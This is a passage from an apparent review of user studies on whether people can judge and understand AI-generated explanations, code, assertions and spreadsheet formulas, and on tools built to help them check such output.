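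The helpfulness ratings show why it's risky to ask users which explanations they like. People rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them afterwards. They rated only 56.5% of the actual traces as helpful. When people found a trace helpful, they judged the answer to be right 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful.

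### More confidence, with or without more accuracy

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing part of a pattern. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a coloured map of the parts of the puzzle that had influenced another model. They could change their answer at each stage.

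| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate without raising their confidence. The explanation did not improve accuracy, but it raised confidence by a small, statistically significant amount (p = 0.010).

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier experiment on checking factual claims, people's average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their judgement was wrong.

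But a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit from explanations. They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. People who also saw the model's explanation answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% of people who saw only its answer and 60% for the model alone. They agreed with more of its right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). They also gave the highest ratings of how well they understood the answers, and in this experiment they performed best too.

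The result contrasts with that of Bansal's team, which also used LSAT questions. The explanations may account for the difference. Cohen's team gave another group the expert arguments from Bansal's experiment, and these people scored only 55.5%. The arguments were at most two sentences long and written to support a given answer. An explanation that lays out the reasoning more fully may give readers more chances to find the faulty step, which would fit the cost-benefit account. Text may have been no help on the visual puzzles because readers had to translate each sentence back into shapes.

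The LSAT result needs repeating because each group had only 20 people. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for the correction of wrong answers, so one of them is probably a misprint. Still, the experiment suggests that explanations can sometimes help people judge an answer. It used a stronger model than most of the other experiments, and readers could follow the argument in ordinary English.

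### Programmers judging generated assertions

Explanations of code often take the form of comments, which are plain-language notes beside the code. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), 173 programmers received a ChatGPT 4 solution to a JavaScript problem they had already tried to solve. Those whose version included comments used more of the AI's code, regardless of their expertise. All of the solutions were correct, so this was not over-reliance. The experiment did not test whether comments would also make programmers use more of a faulty solution.

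Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, directly tested how well programmers can tell correct code from faulty code. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true when a program has finished and raises an error if it isn't, much like a spreadsheet cell that displays an error message unless two totals agree. Some researchers hope programmers can review a few generated assertions instead of reading all the code an AI has written. This works only if programmers can tell a correct assertion from an incorrect one.

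The participants were 86 people who could read Python, about two thirds of them professional developers. Each judged ten assertions, mostly written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each assertion, they saw a short Python function and a description of what it should do. They knew the function was correct and had to decide whether the assertion described it correctly. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

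One function, called `common`, takes two lists, `l1` and `l2`, and returns the elements that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. This assertion about its result, `ret`, is correct:

```python
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))
```

It checks that everything in the result is in both lists, and that the result is sorted and has no repeats. It would also pass an empty result when the lists do have elements in common, but "correct" in this experiment meant only that the assertion never rejects a right result. The next one is incorrect:

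```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1 if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The incorrect assertion can reject a correct result, although it looks like a reasonable restatement of the task. If the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function should return [1]. The assertion keeps each value in the first list that is also in the second list and appears once in the result. Both 1s qualify, so it builds the list [1, 1], compares this with [1] and raises an error. About 92% of the participants who saw the correct assertion recognized it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed that it was wrong.

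This was the most extreme of the 26 functions, but the overall pattern was the same. Participants correctly accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and wrongly accepted 51.0% of the incorrect ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. Their average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

Participants spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they missed. More time may have helped them find the error, or those who suspected an error may have spent longer confirming it. In a follow-up study, ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements. Seven of those 12 were wrong, compared with four of the other 38.

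### What the comments changed

Each assertion appeared with one of four kinds of comment or with none. The table uses the correct assertion about `common` as an example.

| Comment | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact | The result has only elements from both lists, sorted and without repeats |
| Over-specified | Also requires each element to appear exactly once in both lists |
| Under-specified | Leaves out that the result has no repeats |
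| Incorrect | Requires the result to include every shared element, but leaves out the sorting and repeats |
| None | |

Contrary to their prediction, Kaufman and colleagues found that comments did not significantly help programmers judge the assertions, even when the comments described the assertion exactly. Participants spent an average of 105 to 115 seconds when there was a comment, compared with 94 seconds without one. On the cost-benefit account, people had more to read, but the assertion was no easier to check.

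Two results suggest that under-specified comments can do harm, but they involve different comparisons:

- *Accuracy* was lower with under-specified comments than with exact ones. The odds ratio was 0.58 (p = 0.037), which corresponds to roughly 54% correct judgements instead of 67%.
- *Confidence* was higher with under-specified comments than with no comment, at 4.25 compared with 3.99 (p = 0.005).

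Accuracy was 54.3% with under-specified comments and 62.7% with no comments, but Kaufman and colleagues describe that difference only as anecdotal. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that under-specified comments made people both less accurate and more confident than no comments did.

They also did not correct for making several comparisons. This leaves the accuracy result more doubtful than the confidence result. A standard correction for the three comparisons between exact comments and the other kinds lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, so the accuracy result (p = 0.037) would no longer be significant. The confidence result would still be significant after the same correction for four comparisons against no comment, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125.

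If under-specified comments are harmful, it may be because everything in them is true. A programmer who compares such a comment with the assertion finds no contradiction and may stop checking before noticing the condition the comment leaves out.

The participants were programmers, so the experiment can't show how end-user programmers would have done. People who can't read an assertion might depend more on the comment, so a good comment could help them more and a misleading one could do more harm. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also far behind the models of late 2026, which make fewer mistakes of this kind, though the remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to see.

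### What this accuracy would mean for accepted errors

Incorrect assertions made up about half of the experiment, far more than a good assistant would produce. As an illustration, suppose that an assistant gets 90% of its outputs right and that reviewers judge them as Kaufman and colleagues' participants did, so that p = 0.9, r = 0.739 and w = 0.51. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

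(0.1 × 0.51) / (0.9 × 0.739 + 0.1 × 0.51) = 0.071

For 1,000 outputs, the numbers are as follows.

| | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 665 | 51 | 716 |
| Rejected | 235 | 49 | 284 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Reviewing the outputs reduces the share of errors from 10% to about 7.1%, but the reviewers reject 235 right outputs along with the 49 wrong ones, or nearly five right outputs for every error they catch. With an assistant this reliable, real reviewers might accept more outputs, both right and wrong, and so raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

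If the reviewers' confidence followed the same pattern as in the experiment, they would be about as sure of the 51 errors they accepted as of the 665 correct outputs they accepted, so asking how sure they are would not help to find the errors.

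## Whether users understand the code that an assistant wrote

Because an assistant may have written every line of a program, the fact that it works is no longer fair evidence that the user understands it. Researchers have to test comprehension separately, for example by asking people to predict what a program will do.

Suppose a researcher shows the owner of the Acme spreadsheet the formula and the three orders, and points out the stray space that made the formula leave out the order of 300. The researcher then asks what the total will be if the 300 becomes 400. An owner who knows that the formula needs an exact match answers 1,200, while one who thinks only about what they asked the assistant for answers 1,600.

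Researchers also ask people to explain the purpose of part of their own program, have them add a feature without the assistant, or insert bugs for them to find. Each test has a weakness. People who understand a program can still make mistakes when they work out its output by hand. They may also forget function names that they would understand immediately on reopening the file. How well they extend a program depends on its original quality as well as on how well they know it.

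*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) covers 31 studies of tools and teaching methods that use AI to help people understand code. Most of the studies collected opinions, such as how clear an explanation seemed, and only eight measured how well people performed.

### Beginners predict what code will do

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 university students who had taken one introductory Python course and no other computing course. In each of five tasks, students first read a description of a function, with an example, and predicted what it should return for three inputs. They then saw code by Code Llama, an open model released in 2023, and predicted what that code would actually return for the same inputs. Half of the programs had a bug.

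One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list alphabetically. Given "cat" and "dog", it should reverse them to "tac" and "god" and return "god", "tac". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting, and so returned "dog", "cat". A student who assumed that the code matched the description would predict "god", "tac" from both versions.

A student had to get all three predictions right to pass a part of a task. The published figures break down the 160 tasks as follows.

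| | Passed on the code | Failed on the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on the description | 40 | 55 | 95 |
| Failed on the description | 12 | 53 | 65 |
| Total | 52 | 108 | 160 |

Students passed on the code in 52 tasks (32.5%). In another 55 (34.4%), they understood the request but not the code. When students understood the request, they also passed on the code 42% of the time, compared with 18% when they didn't. A pass required correct predictions for all three inputs, so the share of individual predictions that were correct could be much higher than the pass rate. If a student's errors on the three inputs were independent, that share would be 69%.

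Students did much better when the code was correct (p < 0.0001), but this doesn't show that they understood correct code better. When code does what the description asks, a student can pass by repeating the answer they gave for the description, without reading the code. Only the buggy programs test whether a student has followed the code.

With those programs, 29 of the 32 students repeated the expected output at least once when the code returned something else. Zi and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, because they had told students that the code might contain bugs and that the point was to find them. That is plausible, but some students may have repeated the expected output because they had no better answer. Half of the students reported that they had thought some code was wrong but could not work out what it would return, and only three said they had made a mistake because they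 assumed the code worked. A student also needed to repeat the expected output only once in five tasks to be counted among the 29. Students rated their confidence after each part, but Zi and colleagues base their claim of overconfidence on the repeated answers, not on those ratings.

Comments in the code had no clear effect, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest one. Four students complained of too few comments and five of too many. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, even exact comments did not significantly help programmers judge assertions.

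The students had more trouble with the style of the code. Eighteen met Python features they didn't know, such as the notation that reverses a word, and 13 mentioned unfamiliar library functions. One thought a function that calls itself must be a mistake, although this is a standard technique. Most of the code they complained about was the compact, conventional Python that professionals write. A spreadsheet user who knows SUM and IF would have similar trouble with a correct formula built on LAMBDA, which lets users define their own functions.

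### Students who let an agent edit their code

The students in Zi's study did not help produce the code. People who request a program, watch it being written and try it out might understand it better. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested this with 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of noughts and crosses in which each player places two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board.

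Half of the students used an agent that edited their files, showed them each edit to accept or reject, and summarized what it had done. The other half used a restricted chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the program themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers did not tell the students that a test would follow.

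For the test, GPT-5.2 used templates to write 12 multiple-choice questions about each student's own code. Students could see only the snippets included in the questions. Six questions tested recall, for example of which functions the program contained. The other six asked what a snippet was for or how changing it would affect the game. Students then had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way of winning. Everyone used the restricted chatbot for this task, because the researchers doubted that they could enforce a ban on AI.

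Students with the agent built a more accurate game in less time, but scored much lower on the comprehension questions (p < 0.002, d > 0.80). The displayed edits and summaries did not make up for the students not having written the code.

This is strong evidence that agent users knew less about their programs, but some of that knowledge matters more than the rest. People who typed the function names themselves have an advantage on recall questions, and someone who can reopen the file doesn't need to remember the names. Agent users also did worse on questions about what a snippet was for, which is harder to dismiss. But there was no clear gap on questions about the effect of a change, which come closest to what a spreadsheet user has to know before editing a formula.

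The results for added features were also mixed. Agent users did slightly better than chatbot users, probably because they started from a better game. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the first version, agent users did worse, and the researchers conclude that weaker comprehension cancelled out much of the advantage of better code. The adjustment calls for caution because almost anyone could build an accurate game with the agent, but doing so with the chatbot took skill. Comparing students whose first versions were equally good therefore means comparing ordinary agent users with some of the best chatbot users. The analysis also adjusted for scores on a 12-question background quiz, but such a short quiz can't capture every difference in skill.

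Agent users realized that they understood their programs less well, and students' ratings of their own understanding generally matched their test results. The programmers who judged assertions, by contrast, were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Asking people how well they know a whole program may work better than asking whether they are right about one line. Students still preferred the agent, even though they knew they understood less with it. One chatbot user wondered what was "the point of learning all this" when the AI could build the game.

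In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked fifteen graduate students to add one feature to an unfamiliar sports application without AI, then another with GitHub Copilot. After each task, the students answered questions about the application. With Copilot, they completed the first part of the work in about half the time, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2. Their comprehension scores did not differ significantly (52% without Copilot and 48% with it, p = 0.59).

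The study therefore found no sign that Copilot either improved or harmed comprehension, but 15 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Everyone also used Copilot second, when they already knew the application. That familiarity should have raised their scores and may have hidden some harm, although tiredness may have hidden a benefit. The individual results are more informative than the averages. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot by pasting in the first solution it gave, but scored 5 out of 15 on the questions.

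### Finding faults in one's own program

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether people can catch errors in code they produced with AI. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew Java. Each wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot running Qwen3-32B, an open model, and read the description of a third without writing it. The finished programs had to pass the researchers' tests.

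The researchers then planted faults, for example by adding 1 to a number or reversing a condition. Each participant searched for four faults in each of their own programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had not known beforehand that they would be searching for faults.

| | Written alone | Written with the chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
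| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault found (adjusted) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

The last row, which adjusts for differences between tasks and participants, shows that people searched more slowly in code they had produced with the chatbot than in code they had written alone (p = 0.043), but about twice as fast as in unfamiliar code. They had evidently learned something about the program by prompting the chatbot and by reading and correcting its code.

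Whether the chatbot was worth using depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. Participants took an average of 14 minutes 31 seconds to write a program with it and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it, a saving of about ten minutes. In programs written with it, they spent only 30 seconds longer searching for faults, but they missed an average of 0.8 of the four faults instead of 0.46, or roughly one more fault for every three programs. Each program was only a single method, and several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the task.

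The experiment may exaggerate the gap for errors that an assistant itself makes. Participants said they found 59.3% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% in the code produced with the chatbot. Memory helps only when someone has altered a correct program, because a user whose formula was wrong from the start has no correct version to remember.

Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how people checked the two programs before submitting them. Those who used the chatbot could have spent some of the ten minutes on more tests, but generally did not. One described their approach as "tests pass, zap, done." Self-ratings were again somewhat informative, since people who rated their understanding higher found faults faster. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings reported the same understanding of both programs.

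### Understanding a program and learning a skill

Balepur and colleagues distinguish between understanding one's own code and learning a skill that carries over to other code. An accountant who has worked through the formula that an assistant put in F7 may know exactly what it does but be unable to write the next one. A colleague who knows all the functions well but has never read that formula is less able to judge it, though she will find it easier to judge new ones. An experiment on learning therefore provides little evidence about whether people understand the program in front of them.

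In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 people, mostly freelance or professional developers, two short exercises with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could ask a GPT-4o chatbot for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

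The group with AI did worse on the quiz (d = 0.738, p = 0.010) and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the exercises and had to resolve them alone, which was probably good practice.

The 17% gap in scores that Shen and Tamkin describe is a difference in percentage points, not a relative drop. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. However, the paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or 15.4 percentage points, and Anthropic's description of its own chart puts the group without AI at about 65%. The gap is therefore between 15 and 17 percentage points, and the group with AI scored roughly a quarter lower than the group without.

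These averages conceal wide differences within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the users into six patterns.

| How people used the chatbot | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
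| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

People who asked the AI only conceptual questions scored about as well as the group without AI. The 86% score is higher, but it comes from only two people.

### When AI help went with better understanding

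In the studies so far, AI mostly helped people finish a task, but tools that focus on explanation have produced better results. *Ivie* (Yan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which comes from a different team than IntelliExplain, describes an editor that places short explanations beside generated code. If Copilot suggests a line that blurs an image, small labels under the line explain each part of it, such as the number that controls how strong the blur is. The labels appear within seconds and disappear when the user accepts the suggestion.

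The researchers tested Ivie on 32 programmers, nearly all of them master's or doctoral students. Most had little or no experience with the image-processing library used in the tasks. Each completed one five-minute task with Ivie and another with a chatbot that could explain selected code. Both tools used GPT-3.5. After each task, participants answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the main line of generated code. They got 90.2% right after using Ivie and 65.0% after using the chatbot (p < 0.001). Guessing would score 50%, so many had learned little from the chatbot. They also answered faster after using Ivie and rated the work as less demanding.

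This is a large effect, and differences in skill between groups can't explain it because everyone used both tools. It shows that the placement and length of an explanation can greatly affect how well users understand code. The chatbot generally provided the same information. In a sample of 12 participants' sessions, 88.9% of the correct quiz answers exactly matched wording that the chatbot had displayed, but that wording was usually buried in a longer text.

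That match is also the main weakness of the test. For Ivie, the share was 83.3%, so people could often answer by recognizing a label they had just read. A correct answer shows that someone knows what a part of the code is called or controls, but not necessarily that they could predict the result of changing it. The test also covered only one line, and participants were not looking for faults in it. Yan and colleagues compared two ways of explaining generated code, whereas Balepur's team compared generated code with code that students had mostly written themselves. Ivie could therefore be much better than a chatbot and still teach people less than writing the line themselves would.

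An experiment on learning supports the same conclusion. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of their 211 participants access to an AI assistant, then tested everyone without it, under supervision. Fan (2026) reports in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that access raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and that most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

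AI assistance therefore doesn't always weaken learning. Contractor and Reyes assigned access at random, as Shen and Tamkin did, and got the opposite result with about four times as many people. The experiments differed in their tasks and participants, so neither result disproves the other.

### Why usage patterns do not establish cause

People in both experiments chose how to use the assistant, so the results do not establish that users should ask for explanations instead of finished code. Those who ask about concepts may already know more, or care more about learning.

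Suppose 20 people use an assistant, and how they use it doesn't affect their scores on a quiz. Ten are strong programmers who would score 80%, and ten are weak programmers who would score 40%. Eight of the strong programmers and two of the weak ones ask the assistant for explanations, and the other ten people have it write all the code.

| | Strong | Weak | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for explanations | 8 | 2 | 72% |
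| Had the assistant write everything | 2 | 8 | 48% |

The people who asked for explanations score 24 points higher, although asking made no difference to anyone.

In two studies, users who looked over code more also showed better understanding, but looking it over may not be the reason. In Balepur's study, agent users who accepted edits file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while those who let edits through without reviewing them averaged 62%. But the first group had also done better on the background quiz, averaging 71% compared with 60%. In the Copilot study, Qiao and colleagues found that the students who understood the application best went back to look at code after writing it 4.7 times as often as the others. Going back may have helped them understand the application, or they may already have understood it well enough to know what to look at.

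Comprehension can also affect behaviour. Someone who doesn't understand Trio will keep asking the chatbot to fix errors, and will then do badly on a quiz about it. This could explain why the people who asked for repeated fixes averaged 24%, even if the fixes did them no harm.

The pattern isn't consistent. The six agent users in Balepur's study who asked for an explanation of their code had the lowest average comprehension of any group, at 63.5%, just below the 65.4% of those who pasted in the task's requirements. (The paper's text ranks the second group last, but its figures contradict this.) Six people are too few to show that explanations were useless, and some may have asked because they were confused.

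To test whether asking for explanations helps, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive either explanations or finished answers. Fan describes a similar experiment, in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned roughly 1,000 high-school mathematics students to different versions of a GPT-4 tutor or to none. The ordinary version raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam.

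The students were randomly assigned to tutors, so their ability or motivation can't explain the result. It suggests that an assistant's design can prevent the loss, though a loss may have gone undetected. The experiment also doesn't show exactly what the students did differently. As Fan points out, a student can read hints passively or study a finished solution carefully.

### How far students can stand in for spreadsheet users

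None of the experiments on comprehension tested people on spreadsheets, and nearly all the participants had some training in programming. In the review by Qiao and colleagues, 13 of the 31 studies used students and six used professionals. The beginners in Zi's study are probably the closest to typical spreadsheet users, but even they had completed a course in Python.

Spreadsheet users might do worse on the same tests. People without training have fewer ways to work out what an unfamiliar function does, and in Balepur's study, students who knew more about web programming understood their code better whichever tool they used. The students also had time set aside for a single task, while a manager who needs a total before a meeting has less reason to study the formula behind it.

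Other differences favour the spreadsheet user. A formula is usually much shorter than a web game, and its result changes as soon as the user edits a cell, so the user can answer some questions by experimenting. The owner asked about the Acme total could change the 300 to 400 and see the result. Spreadsheet users also often know their data, whereas a student has no experience of how "zic-zac-zoe", as Balepur's team called its game, should behave. Someone who will use a workbook every month also has more reason to learn how it works than a student who will never open the program again.

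The sizes of the gaps are therefore a poor guide to what would happen with spreadsheet users. It is safer to assume that they too can finish a task without understanding the result, because the assistant does work that would otherwise have forced them to think about the details. They probably also tend to predict what a program should do instead of what it does, since a person who can't read a formula has little else to go on.

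Comparing generated code with code that people write themselves matters less for many spreadsheet users, because they could not have written the formula. Without an assistant, they might have copied one from a colleague or an online forum, and they wouldn't necessarily have understood that either. For these users, it would be more useful to compare ways of presenting the same generated formula, as the Ivie experiment did with code. Researchers could then test whether users can predict the total after a clerk adds another order with a stray space.

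## Explanations that users can step through, edit or test

Most explanations in these experiments were text that people could only read. Researchers have also built tools that let users inspect a calculation, change its description and run it again, or stop an agent partway through. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) calls them co-audit tools, meaning tools that help people double-check AI-generated content, and uses spreadsheet calculations as its main example.

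Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, give an example that is useful for comparing the designs. A journalist has a table of astronauts, with each person's total hours in space and a list of their missions, and asks for the average mission length. OpenAI's Codex divides the hours by the number of times "STS", the code for a space-shuttle flight, appears in the list. With hours in column B and missions in column C, the same calculation in Excel would be:

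=B2/((LEN(C2)-LEN(SUBSTITUTE(C2,"STS","")))/3)

This removes every "STS" from the list, measures how much shorter the text has become and divides by three, the length of "STS".

| Missions | Hours | Count of "STS" | Result | Right average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-119, ISS-31/32 | 3,307 | 1 | 3,307 | 1,653.5 |
| STS-8, STS-14 | 400 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Apollo 11 | 195 | 0 | Error | 195 |

The first row is the astronaut Joseph Acaba, and the other two are hypothetical. Anyone would notice the error message in the third row, but Acaba's average looks like an ordinary number even though it is twice what it should be.

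### Helper columns and sample rows

*ColDeco*, by Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, describes an Excel add-in that splits a generated calculation into helper columns, which spreadsheet users often build by hand to simplify a long formula. Here it would add a column counting "STS". Acaba's row would show 1 next to a list of two missions, so the journalist could see the mistake without being able to read the formula. A similar column for the Acme orders would have shown that the third one didn't match, but the prototype could only split calculations that fill a column, not single totals.

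ColDeco also groups rows that the calculation treats alike and displays one row from each group. Two rows belong to the same group if their values match on a few simple properties, such as whether each value is missing or positive. In a long table of astronauts, the rows with errors would form their own group, so the journalist would see one even if the first error was in row 5,000. But Acaba's row, where the average is wrong, would be grouped with correct rows because all its numbers are positive, and the journalist would miss the mistake if ColDeco displayed one of the correct rows.

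Ferdowsi and colleagues tested the add-in with 24 spreadsheet users, 18 of whom were at least moderately experienced programmers. Participants judged four columns that Codex had calculated, with up to seven minutes for each. They had the row groups and a plain-language description in all four tasks, but helper columns in only two.

On two simple tasks, the code was correct, and participants gave the right verdict in 43 of 48 cases. On two harder tasks, the code was wrong for a few rows. Participants diagnosed the fault correctly in 20 of 48 cases, got it wrong in 12 and ran out of time in 16. The high score on the simple tasks is weak evidence that people could judge the code, since someone who accepted every column would have scored 100% on them.

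Helper columns, which show a formula's intermediate values, did not clearly help people find faults. On one of the faulty tasks, seven of the 12 people without the columns found the fault, compared with two of the 12 who had them, though this difference could be due to chance. The fault was in the last of a chain of conditions, and users had to expand the column four times to reach it. People with helper columns were also less confident on this task (p = 0.046), so the columns don't seem to have given them false confidence. Participants still rated the feature 4.5 out of 5 for showing intermediate values.

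Ferdowsi and colleagues did not include a group without ColDeco because they believed it would "likely be trivially better" than having no debugging tool. In the SmellChecker experiment, however, people found fewer faults with a tool than without one, so this isn't a safe assumption.

### Editing a restated request

Liu and colleagues' tool turns the generated code back into English instructions that the user can edit and send again. They call this *grounded abstraction matching*, because it shows users how to phrase a request at the level of detail the model needs. A program writes the instructions from the code using fixed rules, not a language model. In the astronaut example, the first step creates a column for mission length, and the second fills it by dividing each person's hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in their list of missions.

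The journalist can see the faulty count in the second step, replace it with the number of commas plus one, and run the calculation again.

The instructions can also reveal the model's unstated choices. When Codex counted the Super Bowls that New Orleans had hosted instead of those it had won, one of the restated steps selected rows by the column "Host City". One participant changed this to "Winner" and got code that used the right column.

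However, an instruction that describes the code well doesn't always reproduce it. When the researchers sent unedited instructions back to Codex, the output was the same about 85% of the time. A user who corrects one step therefore also has to check that the others haven't changed.

In the study, 12 people used this tool and 12 used a version that gave general advice, such as describing the task in steps. Everyone completed all three tasks. The group with the restated instructions took longer on average (32 minutes 38 seconds against 27 minutes 51 seconds) and needed more attempts on the third task (4.5 against 2.4), but neither difference was statistically significant.

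Liu and colleagues report that the instructions gave people more confidence, a greater sense of control and a better idea of how to word requests. But every participant succeeded, so the study can't show whether the instructions help people reject a wrong answer. The tables had only about 25 rows, so participants could check most results by eye. The researchers also counted an answer as right when a participant had slightly misread the task, for example by leaving out houses built in 1970 itself.

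### Editing one step at a time

SQLucid, the database tool by Tian and colleagues, lets users change one step of a query without regenerating the rest. It describes the query in numbered steps, and when the user clicks on a step, it shows the data at that point. For example, a user might want to know which airport sent the most flights to the top destination in the first quarter of 2022, but one step reads "Keep the records where month is January." The user can change this to January to March, then add a step that limits the data to 2022.

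Tian and colleagues compared SQLucid with two earlier tools, MISP and DIY, using the same model to write the first query in each. MISP gives users multiple-choice questions about uncertain parts of the query, and DIY lets them change names and values with drop-down menus. Thirty university students, half of whom had never used SQL, used all three tools and had ten minutes with each to do eight tasks.

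| | MISP | DIY | SQLucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 8 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Completed tasks that were right | 56% | 67% | 85% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 5.29 | 6.42 |

The second row directly measures over-reliance, because participants decided for themselves when a task was complete. Of the answers they accepted, 44% were wrong with MISP, 33% with DIY and 15% with SQLucid. The first query was right about half the time with each tool. People who had never used SQL got almost as many tasks right with SQLucid as experts did (5.4 against 5.9).

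Some of the improvement probably came from easier repairs rather than better detection. For example, DIY had no menu for adding a step, even if a user suspected one was missing from a query. SmBoP, the model that wrote the queries, is also far weaker than current language models, so users had many more errors to find than they would today.

In a second study, eight people used SQLucid with and without each of two features, one that shows intermediate results and one that highlights the data each step refers to. With the text alone, they completed 4.9 tasks and got 81.6% of them right. With both features, they completed 6.4 tasks and got 84.3% right. Their confidence rose significantly, but the increase in accuracy was too small to mean much with eight people.

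Even someone who knows the tool well can miss a mismatch between the request and the data. The first author tried SQLucid on 100 tasks and got 89 right. Five of the 11 failures were misunderstandings. In one, the query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database listed it as "France". A description of that step as keeping only French citizens sounds right, as the description of the Acme formula did.

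The tool in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) also lets users edit the assumptions behind a calculation. One version shows the assumptions and code for each step, while another shows the assumptions for the whole task, then a plan, then the code. The journalist might see the assumption that every mission has the code "STS" and correct it before the assistant writes the formula. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports that these designs made people feel more in control but did not improve their performance.

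### Stopping an agent at each step

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PISTA, a spreadsheet agent built as an Excel add-in that runs mainly on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Before it starts, PISTA lists the decisions it will probably have to make, such as how to handle missing values, and the user can change them. It then pauses whenever it has changed data or formulas, or made a choice that affects later steps.

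In the astronaut example, PISTA would pause after filling the new column. A side panel would explain the step and show the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. The journalist could ask why the formula looks for "STS", or tell the agent to count commas instead. If later steps depended on the result, PISTA would redo them in a new branch and keep the old version for comparison. The researchers added branches after testing a prototype on eight people, five of whom were reluctant to edit a step because they couldn't predict what else would change.

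The main study had 16 participants: 12 graduate students and four professionals in financial analytics. Each did one task with PISTA and one with a version of the same agent without these features, which edited the workbook directly and then summarized what it had done. The tasks were based on real questions from Excel forums. Each had five parts and took up to about 15 minutes. One task was to calculate prices from a separate sheet, summarize the costs and colour the cells according to rules.

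| | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task's parts completed correctly | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Coded segments in users' accounts of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |

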